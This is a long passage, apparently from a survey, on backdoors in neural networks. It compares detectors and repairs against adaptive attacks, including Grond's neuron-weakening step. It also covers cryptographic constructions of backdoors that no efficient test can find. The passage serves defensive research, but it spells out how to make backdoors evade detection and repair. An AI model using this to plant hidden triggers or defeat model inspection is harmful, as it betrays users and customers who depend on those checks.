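Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor look for different signs of a backdoor. FreeEagle looks for a class that dominates the network's internal representations, and DeBackdoor searches for a trigger that succeeds on as many images as possible. In tests, all four detectors caught the strong versions of two simple backdoors but missed the weakened versions. On CIFAR-10, for instance, FreeEagle's anomaly score fell from 2.5 to 0.2, below its threshold of 1.

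DeBackdoor's results show the effect of weakening the backdoor most directly. It scores triggers using a smoothed version of the attack success rate. On CIFAR-10, the best trigger it found scored 0.91 for the strong backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model. For LIRA, whose triggers are image-specific, weakening similarly lowered the target class's score from 0.98 to 0.12. The attacker doesn't need to know which of these detectors the defender will run, because all of them rely on a trigger that works consistently.

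The weakened backdoor is still useful to an attacker who keeps a copy of the model, because they can test triggered images privately and submit only those that succeed. If each triggered image had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that worked. Riaz and Yu also took triggered images that had failed and adjusted them until the model gave the target class. This took about two optimisation steps on average, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model.

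But an attacker with a copy of a model can fool it without a backdoor, and 30 steps take very little computing time. Saving 28 of them would hardly justify planting a backdoor. A better reason is that backdoor attacks are more durable. When Riaz and Yu reduced the number of colours in the images and blurred them, they undid 80% of the attacks on the clean model but almost none of the backdoor attacks. The attacker still gives up a good deal, because a sticker on a road sign that works once in 20 views is of little use, and the private search requires control over the exact input that reaches the model. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

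### Who moves last

In most adaptive tests, the attacker adapts to a published defence, which then stays fixed. In practice, the defence can change after the attack. A supplier can't change a model's weights after delivery, but the customer can inspect the model again years later with a method that didn't exist when the attacker trained it. The attacker can still choose new inputs after delivery, as the search for images that activate a weakened backdoor shows.

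*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-round competition held in 2022 in which the defenders moved last. In one part of the first round, entrants built backdoored networks that were meant to be hard to detect. The organisers ran several detectors on each entry and ranked highest the networks that were hardest to tell apart from clean ones (CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2022). They then used the winning method to train the networks for the final round, in which entrants competed to detect them.

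Mazeika and colleagues note that few researchers had previously studied backdoors designed to be hard to detect. They report that entrants greatly improved on strong existing methods for detecting backdoors and recovering triggers. That improvement is reported for the detection tasks as a whole, so it doesn't establish how much defenders reduced the evasive networks' advantage.

*Game of Trojans* (2022) trained a backdoor and a detector against each other. The resulting backdoor evaded the detector every time on all the datasets. The same detector always caught an ordinary backdoor on handwritten digits and satellite images, but missed it on CIFAR-10, possibly because the researchers had optimised the detector for the adaptive backdoor. If so, preparing a detector for a sophisticated attack can make it worse at catching a simple one.

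Sahabandu (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, a later paper with the same main title, analysed a game in which the attacker and the detector both keep retraining. The detector judges a model by its outputs on altered inputs. Sahabandu proved that the game ends with the attacker evading the detector while keeping the backdoor effective. The proof covers only this type of detector and assumes that the attacker can respond every time the detector changes, which a supplier who has already delivered the model can't do.

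Adapting takes effort for defenders too. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another, and that the TrojAI teams needed significant work to make a method work for a new kind.

### What a fair adaptive test requires

Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This contradicts the claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen. However, a paper can consider an adaptive attacker and still test one badly. The other attacks in these papers were also often old, and the newest of the five most used dated from 2021.

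In a fair test, the attacker knows the defence fully and makes a serious attempt to evade it. Researchers who design the attack on their own defence have little incentive to make that attack strong. The attacker must also stay within the usual limits. When Pang and colleagues compared attack success in TROJANZOO, they capped the loss of clean accuracy at 3 percentage points, because otherwise an attack could look strong simply by damaging the model. Visibility needs a similar limit, but only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

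To separate the gain from knowing the defence from the gain from optimising the trigger, researchers should also test a fixed-trigger attack designed with the same knowledge of the defence. Abad and colleagues similarly ask researchers who tune their own defence to spend equal effort tuning the defences they compare it with.

The defender should then be able to respond, for example by choosing a new threshold, and the test should include clean models to measure how many false alarms the new threshold causes. The test should also include simple attacks such as BadNets. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets still had a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100 against one defence that clusters the training data.

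A single run is also not enough to show whether an adaptive attack beats a defence, because the result may be due to chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences.

Testing adaptive attacks takes a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for about 2,800 experiments with five standard attacks. An equally broad comparison of adaptive attacks would take much longer, because the attacker has to design and train a separate attack for each defence.

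## Traces a hidden backdoor leaves in the weights

A backdoor can show up in the input, in the network's internal representation of that input, and in the weights. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) examined all three. For the input, they measured how much the trigger changes the image. For the representation, they recorded the activations just before the network's final layer and checked whether triggered images formed a separate group from clean ones. For the weights, they checked whether the backdoor was concentrated in a few neurons.

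The joint attacks described so far mainly conceal changes to the input and to the model's behaviour. The specificity loss in Pang and colleagues' objective, for instance, measures changes in predictions, not in weights. Many different sets of weights produce almost the same predictions, and nothing in the objective makes the weights resemble a clean network's.

### Why a faint trigger needs sensitive neurons

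A trigger that barely changes the image still has to change the output completely, so the network must turn a small difference into a large one. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, built a defence on this observation. They describe each neuron by its Lipschitz constant L, the most that its response can change per unit of change in the input. (A neuron here means a channel, one filter's responses across the whole image.) For a neuron with response a, an image x and a trigger r,

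‖a(x + r) − a(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖r‖

If the trigger has a size of 2 and must change the neuron's response by 10, L has to be at least 5. Shrinking the trigger to 0.5 raises that minimum to 20.

The attacker can get around this by spreading the response over many neurons, so that no single one has to stand out, or by aligning the trigger with a direction to which the network is already sensitive.

A defender can calculate an upper limit on L from the weights alone. For neuron k in layer l, the limit is

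size of the neuron's own weights · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where each s is the largest factor by which one of the earlier layers can stretch its input. Neurons in the same layer share these factors, so the defender only has to compare the neurons' own weights. Zheng and colleagues' method, CLP, deletes the neurons whose value is far above the average for their layer. It requires no images and no guess about the trigger.

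Other parameter-space defences need a few clean images. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) found that small, deliberate changes to the neurons can make a backdoored network misbehave without any trigger, while a clean network is much less sensitive to them. Its method, ANP, deletes the neurons most sensitive to these changes. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network to shrink unusually large weights. In I-BAU, the defender searches for input changes that mislead the network and trains it to ignore them.

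Adding noise to the neurons can also help detect a backdoor. *BAN* (2024) used this method on SSDT, an attack that keeps the representations of triggered images close to those of clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the SSDT models, but adding noise revealed a difference between their weights and those of clean models.

### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran the broadest test of whether hidden backdoors survive such defences. They used 12 existing attacks and 17 defences, though not in every combination. Nine defences repair a model, four by pruning and five by fine-tuning, and on CIFAR-10 they applied all nine to every attack. They used the other eight, which detect backdoored models, triggered inputs or poisoned training data, mainly to test their own attack. For repairs, the defender had at most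 5% of the training images, and usually 1%.

The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after three of the nine repairs. The last column gives the highest rate that remained after any of the nine.

| Attack | What the attacker does | No defence | ANP | CLP | FT-SAM | Highest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | pastes on a small patch | 100 | 1 | 49 | 3 | 76 |
| Blend | mixes in a fixed pattern | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
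| WaNet | warps the image slightly | 99 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input-aware | generates a pattern for each image | 97 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| AdvDoor | adds one faint noise pattern | 100 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 100 |
| BppAttack | reduces the colour detail | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| LC | poisons images but keeps their labels | 100 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 94 |
| Narcissus | keeps labels, adds optimised noise | 100 | 49 | 98 | 24 | 98 |
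| Adap-Blend | blends in a pattern, disguises the representation | 100 | 68 | 100 | 22 | 100 |
| SSDT | varies the trigger, targets chosen classes | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DFST | changes the image's style | 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 94 |
| DFBA | edits a few weights directly | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 100 |

The FT-SAM repair cut the success rate of all 12 attacks to below 25% and lowered no model's clean accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. A defender could therefore apply it to every downloaded model without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

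The choice of repair matters, however. Fine-Pruning, the oldest of the nine repairs, left six attacks with success rates above 90%. It almost completely disabled DFBA's backdoor, which runs through a single neuron in each layer, but that backdoor still worked every time after I-BAU.

WaNet, BppAttack, SSDT and the input-aware attack held up worst against the repairs overall, although their designers had hidden them carefully in the input or the representation. BadNets, which uses a plain patch, survived more of the repairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack that changes the image very little has to rely on more influential features inside the network, which is consistent with the argument from sensitivity.

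They measured the trigger-activated change, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, which is the average difference between a neuron's response to an image with the trigger and its response to the same image without it. In the backdoored models, some of the 512 neurons they plotted had much higher values than any in a clean model. Deleting the neurons with the highest values disabled all ten attacks they tried this on, while the models stayed accurate on clean images. A real defender can't use this test because they don't have the trigger, but the results show that these backdoors depend on neurons the models don't need for their normal task.

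The results were weaker on larger images. Xu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on 200 ImageNet classes, with a newer network design and three repairs. AdvDoor still worked on at least 61% of triggered images after each repair. SSDT, which had done very badly on CIFAR-10, worked on 94% after CLP and 76% after FT-SAM.

### The jointly trained attack

Of the 12 attacks, only the input-aware one by Nguyen and Tran clearly trains the trigger and the model together. DFST (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*) also uses a generator, but trains it before the model. SSDT adds terms for its varying triggers to the training loss, and may or may not train those triggers jointly with the model. Xu and colleagues did not test LIRA or the co-optimisation attack by Pang and colleagues.

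The four pruning defences cut the input-aware attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 97.1% to between 0.4% and 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Nguyen and Tran's objective has no term for the weights, and training evidently left the backdoor in neurons that a defender could remove.

Nguyen and Tran reported that Fine-Pruning could not remove their backdoor, but they tested only the pruning step. The attack kept working as long as the model remained accurate. When Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model after pruning, attack success fell to 1.2%. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 2.2%, so its omission from the earlier test probably explains most of the disagreement.

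One attack can't represent all joint attacks. In the TROJANZOO tests, Pang and colleagues' joint attack usually still worked after the customer had retrained the whole CIFAR-10 model. The two experiments used different triggers and training procedures, so it isn't clear why one backdoor was so much more durable. A trigger tuned to the model may work with a smaller increase in the neurons' sensitivity, but nobody has measured this in these tests of Pang and colleagues' attack.

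Joint optimisation therefore reliably hides a backdoor only from checks that resemble something in its objective. It may also help against other checks, but the attacker can't count on this. Pang and colleagues' attack, for example, lowered the Neural Cleanse score without being tuned to do so.

### Grond

Xu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, that is meant to be hard to find in all three places. Its trigger is a single faint noise pattern that exploits directions in which networks are already sensitive, so it pushes many different images towards the target class even in a network without a backdoor. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. During training, the attacker repeatedly applies a version of CLP's sensitivity test and weakens the neurons that stand out, which forces the backdoor to spread over more of the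 network instead of relying on a few exceptional neurons.

Grond optimises its trigger and weights one after the other rather than together. The attacker computes the trigger on a stand-in model and freezes it before training the model to be delivered, so the weights adjust to a fixed trigger.

The table compares Grond with the input-aware attack, in rounded percentages of triggered images that received the target class.

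| Dataset | Attack | No defence | CLP | FT-SAM | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Input-aware | 97 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grond | 98 | 88 | 80 | 94 |
| German traffic signs | Input-aware | 100 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | Grond | 95 | 93 | 72 | 94 |
| ImageNet subset | Input-aware | 100 | 84 | 1 | 15 |
| ImageNet subset | Grond | 94 | 94 | 95 | 88 |

Grond, which used a frozen trigger, was much harder to remove than an attack trained jointly, because its designers had taken the weights into account. When Xu and colleagues left out the step that weakens prominent neurons, CLP reduced Grond's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 4%, compared with 88% when the step was included. On InceptionNeXt, a newer network design, FT-SAM reduced it to 2% without the step and 92% with it. CLP barely affected either version on InceptionNeXt, so Grond's survival against CLP on the ImageNet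 subset, which used the same family of networks, is weak evidence that the step helps.

Five model inspection methods also did poorly. Out of 20 Grond models trained with the most poisoned data, Neural Cleanse and TABOR each flagged five, a third method flagged three, and Unicorn and a fifth method flagged none. Unicorn tends to report every class as a target even in clean models, so its zero reflects a failure of the detector rather than Grond's stealth. Of two input filters, one caught 24% of triggered images but also rejected 18% of clean ones, and the other caught none.

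### What still weakened it

Grond's resistance to repair depended on the network. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM cut the attack's success rate from 81% to 17%. On VGG16, I-BAU cut it from 95% to 15% when the trigger came from a stand-in network of a different design, but only from 90% to 77% when the stand-in was also a VGG16. On InceptionNeXt, the success rate after FT-SAM was 2% with a mismatched stand-in and 90% with a matching one. A matching stand-in made little difference against FT-SAM on DenseNet121, and on a fourth design it made the attack easier to remove with one defence. A trigger fitted to the network can therefore help a backdoor survive repair, so true joint optimisation might strengthen Grond, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

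Changing the labels of the poisoned images made the attack less robust in some settings. Xu and colleagues found that the relabelled version worked on every triggered image before any repair. After repair with FT-SAM, it never worked when 5% of the training data were poisoned, but it still worked 99% of the time when 0.5% were. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered the standard attack's success rate only from 98% to 90%, and reduced the model's clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

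The repairs also ran for a limited time. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that fine-tuning always works if it runs long enough, because it then amounts to retraining. A defender who hired a supplier to avoid the cost of training may not want to fine-tune for that long.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences adapted to Grond. In one, they gave the defender the actual trigger and deleted the neurons that responded to it most. Clean accuracy fell along with attack success, so the backdoor relied on neurons that the model also used for clean images. In the other, they added noise to the neurons. The backdoor still worked on almost every triggered image when the noise was strong enough to lower a clean model's accuracy from 95% to 82%. They did not report how other backdoors respond to the same noise, so it is hard to say whether this resistance is unusual.

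Hiding a backdoor may itself leave traces, which neither test checked for. Tajalli and colleagues later measured the highest neuron sensitivity in each model, using Zheng and colleagues' limit. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.1 in a clean model and between 3.4 and 4.6 in 15 Grond models. A defender who flagged unusually low values as well as high ones might catch some Grond models. The evidence is thin because the comparison includes only one clean model per dataset, the measure varies by about 17% between training runs, and the gap disappeared on Tiny ImageNet.

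### What each added goal costs

Grond supports the view that an attacker can overcome the limits of joint optimisation by adding a term to the objective for every check the defender might run. If each term made the attack much weaker or more visible, adding more of them would eventually make the attack not worthwhile.

The direct evidence suggests that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights with little loss of performance. Adding the step that weakens prominent neurons lowered Grond's clean accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on InceptionNeXt, and barely changed its attack success. The step also helped BadNets, Blend and three other attacks survive ANP, but did little for WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack. Xu and colleagues think these three rely too heavily on prominent features to work without them, so hiding a backdoor with a jointly trained trigger may reduce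 performance more.

The step also requires the attacker to control training. When Xu and colleagues tried to get the same effect only by choosing the poisoned images, CLP reduced attack success from 91% to 6%.

Tajalli and colleagues' comparison suggests greater drawbacks. They tested ten attacks on four datasets and ranked each attack's traces from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). The table shows which attack left the smallest traces in each place.

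| Attack | Input | Representation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No attack had the smallest traces in all three. The smallest traces in the representation and the weights also came with lower attack success. Adap-Patch's faintest trace in the representation was in a model where the attack worked on only 42% of triggered images. Even with the larger share of poisoned data, Grond's success ranged from 93% on CIFAR-10 to 59% on CIFAR-100, while BadNets worked almost every time on all four datasets.

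Grond's success is lower partly because it keeps the correct labels, so the attacker can poison only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100. Narcissus has the same restriction and reached only 71% success on that dataset, even though it doesn't limit the weights. Narcissus also used a much stronger trigger, so the remaining difference could come from Grond's fainter trigger rather than from hiding the backdoor in the weights.

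It is also uncertain whether attackers must choose between hiding in the input and hiding in the weights. Across 76 backdoored models, attacks that left smaller traces in the input tended to leave larger ones in the weights (correlation −0.24). But models made with the same attack resemble each other, and once Tajalli and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. Attacks that left smaller traces in the representation tended to leave smaller ones in the weights too (correlation 0.35, interval 0.20 to 0.49). An attacker who reduces one of these may therefore also reduce the other somewhat.

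These correlations describe attacks that researchers have already built, most of which were designed to hide in only one or two places. They can't show how well an attack could do if its designer optimised it to hide in all three.

The attacker's list of terms would also have to cover defences that don't exist yet. Cheng and colleagues designed DFST in 2020 partly to avoid leaving a few compromised neurons. They repeatedly found the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and retrained the model to rely on others, and the result evaded Neural Cleanse and ABS. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Fine-Pruning left DFST at 94%, but ANP and CLP, published in 2021 and 2022, each reduced it to about 4%. Cryptographic constructions, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends to modern networks, are designed to avoid this problem by hiding a backdoor from every efficient test.

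## Whether a backdoor can be made impossible to detect

Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable only if every efficient test fails to find it, including tests that nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined this idea precisely in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* and built backdoors that meet the definition.

### What undetectable means

Training involves random choices, so an honest training procedure can produce many different models, and so can an attacker's version of it. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to choose between the two procedures and gives a defender the resulting model. The defender has to decide which procedure produced it. The advantage of a test is

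|share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged|

A test that flags 60% of backdoored models and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05, the difference between the two rates. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient test becomes negligible as the models grow. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

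Undetectability has a black-box version, in which the defender can only submit inputs and see the model's answers, and a white-box version, in which the defender also has the weights and the training data. Both are much stronger requirements than evading a list of known detectors.

An undetectable backdoor must also leave clean accuracy almost unchanged, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test.

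### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

The company can do this with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key that can check signatures but can't forge them. The company adds to the network a small checking circuit that treats most of the application as a message and the minor details as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the network's normal answer. To activate the backdoor, the company signs an application and writes the signature into the minor details.

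Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this signature-based backdoor can be added to any model and is black-box undetectable, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. A defender who queries the model would have to forge a signature to see an unusual answer. Examples of triggered inputs don't help anyone create new ones.

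The backdoor isn't white-box undetectable, because a defender who reads the weights may notice the circuit that checks signatures. They still couldn't produce triggered inputs, but could use the circuit to filter them out, since it detects every valid signature.

### A secret in the random weights

To achieve white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay untrained. In their main example, called random Fourier features, each hidden neuron computes

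cos(2π(g·x + b))

where x is the input, g is a random list of weights and b is a random number. Training only decides how to weight the neurons' outputs when adding them up. The sign of the total gives the class.

In outline, the attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each neuron's random weights g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus or minus whole cycles, which have no effect. Every neuron's output changes sign, so their total does too, and the network gives the opposite answer. This works whatever the network learned in training, so the attacker can use the customer's data and training algorithm unchanged and tamper only with the random numbers.

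Anyone who knows k can reveal the backdoor by calculating g·k for a few neurons. A defender who doesn't know k would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell these weights from ordinary random ones. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are hard, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if it uses all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. Its guarantee assumes that a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), is hard.

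The lattice assumption is widely trusted because much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, depends on it. In July, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) wrote in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme and were not expected to. But in December, the *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried reports that Anthropic's Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. It isn't clear whether these flaws affect the lattice problems used here.

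The backdoor also has practical weaknesses. Its trigger is always the same vector, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the trigger can be much smaller than a natural adversarial change, but Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's. An attacker might therefore gain nothing from using the backdoor, even if it is undetectable.

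### Drawing the trigger and the model together

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor for deeper networks that gives the attacker a provable advantage over everyone else. The first layer must have random weights that training does not change, and it must output fewer values than it receives. The attacker draws a random list z of plus and minus ones, then draws each row of the first layer so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input changes it a great deal but hardly changes what the later layers receive.

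Under standard lattice assumptions, somebody who has only the finished layer can't efficiently find such a list. A defender with unlimited computing power could find one, but would learn little about whether an attacker had planted it, because honest layers contain such lists too. For a layer that compresses n values to m, any test's advantage in telling a backdoored layer from an honest one is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is about 0.1 for a layer that compresses 10,000 values to 100, so the backdoor is truly undetectable only in the limit of very strong compression.

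This backdoor makes the network treat two very different inputs as nearly identical, which could cause a false match in a recognition system. It doesn't let the attacker choose an arbitrary input and have it classified as a chosen class. It also requires the network's later layers to roughly preserve distances, which ordinary networks don't necessarily do.

Joint optimisation also produces a matching trigger and model, but it gives no such guarantee. Its objective does not stop a defender from running a similar search, as Neural Cleanse does. In the cryptographic constructions, the attacker draws the secret first and builds the model around it, using a distribution chosen so that nobody can efficiently recover the secret from the model. There is no reason to expect that lowering the attack loss alone would produce such a pair.

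An attacker could in principle hide a backdoor in a much wider range of networks using obfuscation, which rewrites a program to conceal how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues note that one such construction from 2024 is far from practical and requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits. A defender would find such circuits suspicious in an ordinary network.

### Sparse secrets in trained networks

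Choudhary and colleagues tried to extend a white-box guarantee to ordinary image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their optimised trigger shifts the output of the network's unchanged early layers in a secret direction. The attacker alters the weights of the final layers so that this shift produces the target class, and adds random noise to hide the alteration.

The guarantee relies on a problem called sparse PCA, in which a defender receives a set of random vectors and has to decide whether they vary more than expected in one unknown direction. The direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient method can detect the extra variation when it is weak enough. Choudhary and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, no efficient test can reliably tell their backdoored network from the same network with only the noise added.

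#### Compared with what?

The honest model in this theorem is therefore a network with deliberately added noise, which an ordinary supplier wouldn't deliver. Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison by showing that the noise hardly changes the network's behaviour, since the noisy network agreed with the original on 97% to nearly 100% of test images. They argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy network as clean, and so can't reject the backdoored one either.

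But a defender doesn't have to accept every clean model. If honest suppliers don't add noise, a marketplace could reject any model that shows signs of it. This would cause few false alarms in practice, although it would also reject the harmless noisy network in the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a test is possible, which would depend on how well a defender could distinguish the added noise from the natural irregularity of trained weights.

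#### The tested networks

The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide. For the widths in the experiments, it requires a certain measure of the hidden signal's strength to be well below about 1. In the tested networks this measure was between 128 and 1,164. Choudhary and colleagues point out that it didn't increase systematically with width, which is compatible with the theorem's limit, but the values were still far outside the range where the theorem shows detection is hard.

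On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network averaged 86.8% accuracy with only the noise and 78.3% with the backdoor, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 4.3 percentage points. If the accuracies follow normal distributions, a defender who flagged every such network below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 2% of the clean ones. The difference between those rates gives this very simple test an advantage of about 0.93, although the defender has to know what accuracy to expect.

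The test would work less well on the vision transformer, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. This 0.2-point loss is smaller than the lower figure of 1.5 points in the paper's summary. The transformer is therefore the better example of a hard-to-notice backdoor, but its hidden signal was also hundreds of times too strong for the theorem to apply.

The proof also treats the changes to different neurons as independent, even though the target class always receives the strongest signal in the attack. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this can't help a defender who doesn't know the secret direction, but it means the attack doesn't exactly match the random vectors in the sparse PCA problem.

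#### The detectors

The advantage averaged 0.12 across Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn, but it varied widely. FeatureRE flagged either all or none of the models in most settings, so its results give almost no evidence about stealth. Unicorn's advantage reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations of network and dataset. In one of these, it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the ten clean ones.

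Neural Cleanse's average advantage was 0.14, which could easily be luck. Choudhary and colleagues took the absolute value of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out in the average. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of them at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16. The attack therefore seems to evade Neural Cleanse, but this is the usual kind of evidence, which covers only one detector.

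### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a backdoor in a model might still recognise a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility because the results of Goldwasser and colleagues show that inspecting the model alone can be hopeless. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which gives each input one of two labels.
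2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong label on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can examine the whole function and draw more inputs from the distribution. In joint optimisation terms, ε limits the specificity loss.

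#### Why chance picks the trigger

The game would be unfair to the defender if the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f. Suppose each available function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger, and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or the backdoored function, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an input that is almost certainly a different one. The defender could therefore only guess which function it had been given.

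This attacker has removed an exception from f instead of adding one. The game prevents this by picking the trigger after the attacker has committed to f. The attacker then needs a method that can plant a backdoor at almost any input, and usually has to add an exception to f.

#### Predicting the honest answer

The defender can exploit this strangeness by labelling a sample of other inputs with the suspect function, using them to predict what label the input in question should have, and repeating this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the label the function actually gives, the defender rejects the input.

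The method works if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of the available functions as the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one label in a million, each prediction can use about 200,000 examples with little risk of including a changed one. With enough repetitions, Christiano and colleagues' proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

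The general version of this defence can take far too long to run. An efficient version exists if the functions can be learned efficiently from examples, but Christiano and colleagues also proved that learning isn't always necessary. A decision tree, for example, classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about it. If the inputs are random strings of bits, the defender can count the questions each input needs and reject those that need too many. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of a long series of questions. The defender rejects few normal inputs, since in a tree with 1,000 possible end points, at most about 0.1% of random inputs need more than 20 questions.

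Other functions can't be defended efficiently, even when the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues proved this for general logic circuits of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. The attacker obfuscates both the original circuit and the backdoored one. No efficient defender can then tell whether the circuit it receives treats the given input as a special case.

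### What this means for optimised attacks

None of the proofs of undetectability applies to weights that an attacker finds by ordinary joint optimisation. The proofs depend on a distribution of honest models that the attacker can imitate, such as random weights in an untrained layer. Nobody has an exact description of the weights that honest training produces in a deep network, so it is hard even to define a perfect imitation. A jointly optimised backdoor may be very hard to find, but the evidence for this comes from tests rather than proofs.

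The defence by prediction doesn't apply to joint optimisation either, because the attacker chooses the trigger to suit the model, which the game forbids. Real attacks also change too many predictions for the guarantee to be useful. In Pang and colleagues' tests on single images, changing only the model lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, so it changed at least 0.12% of predictions. With ε at 0.12%, the guarantee is better than guessing only if the VC dimension is below about 28. For standard deep networks, the VC dimension grows at least as fast as the number of weights, which is often in the millions. Filters such as STRIP may still work on these networks, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

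*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender when the rule that decides which inputs are triggered enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, and the result is about reconstructing the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who optimise the training inputs against a secret or edit the weights directly, so it doesn't rule out a cryptographic backdoor from a supplier with full control.

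A supplier could add the signature backdoor to any classifier, so a customer who can only query a model can never rule out a backdoor by testing it. There is no comparable proof that inspection must fail when the customer has the weights of an ordinary trained network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though it could produce a model that is obscure in a looser sense. They suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model.

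## Attackers with less control, and language models

An attacker who only contributes training data can't set the final weights, so choosing the best trigger is a circular problem. The best trigger depends on the model the victim will train, and that model depends on the triggered data the attacker supplies.

An attacker who does not control training usually uses a stand-in model. The attacker guesses how the victim will train, trains the stand-in the same way in private while optimising the trigger with it, and then releases only the poisoned data. The attack works if it transfers, meaning the victim's model learns to respond to the trigger as the stand-in did. Transfer is plausible because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features, but earlier results were mixed. Marksman's generator also worked on new classifiers trained from scratch, while Grond's trigger sometimes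 needed a stand-in of the same design to survive repair.

### Poisoning images without changing their labels

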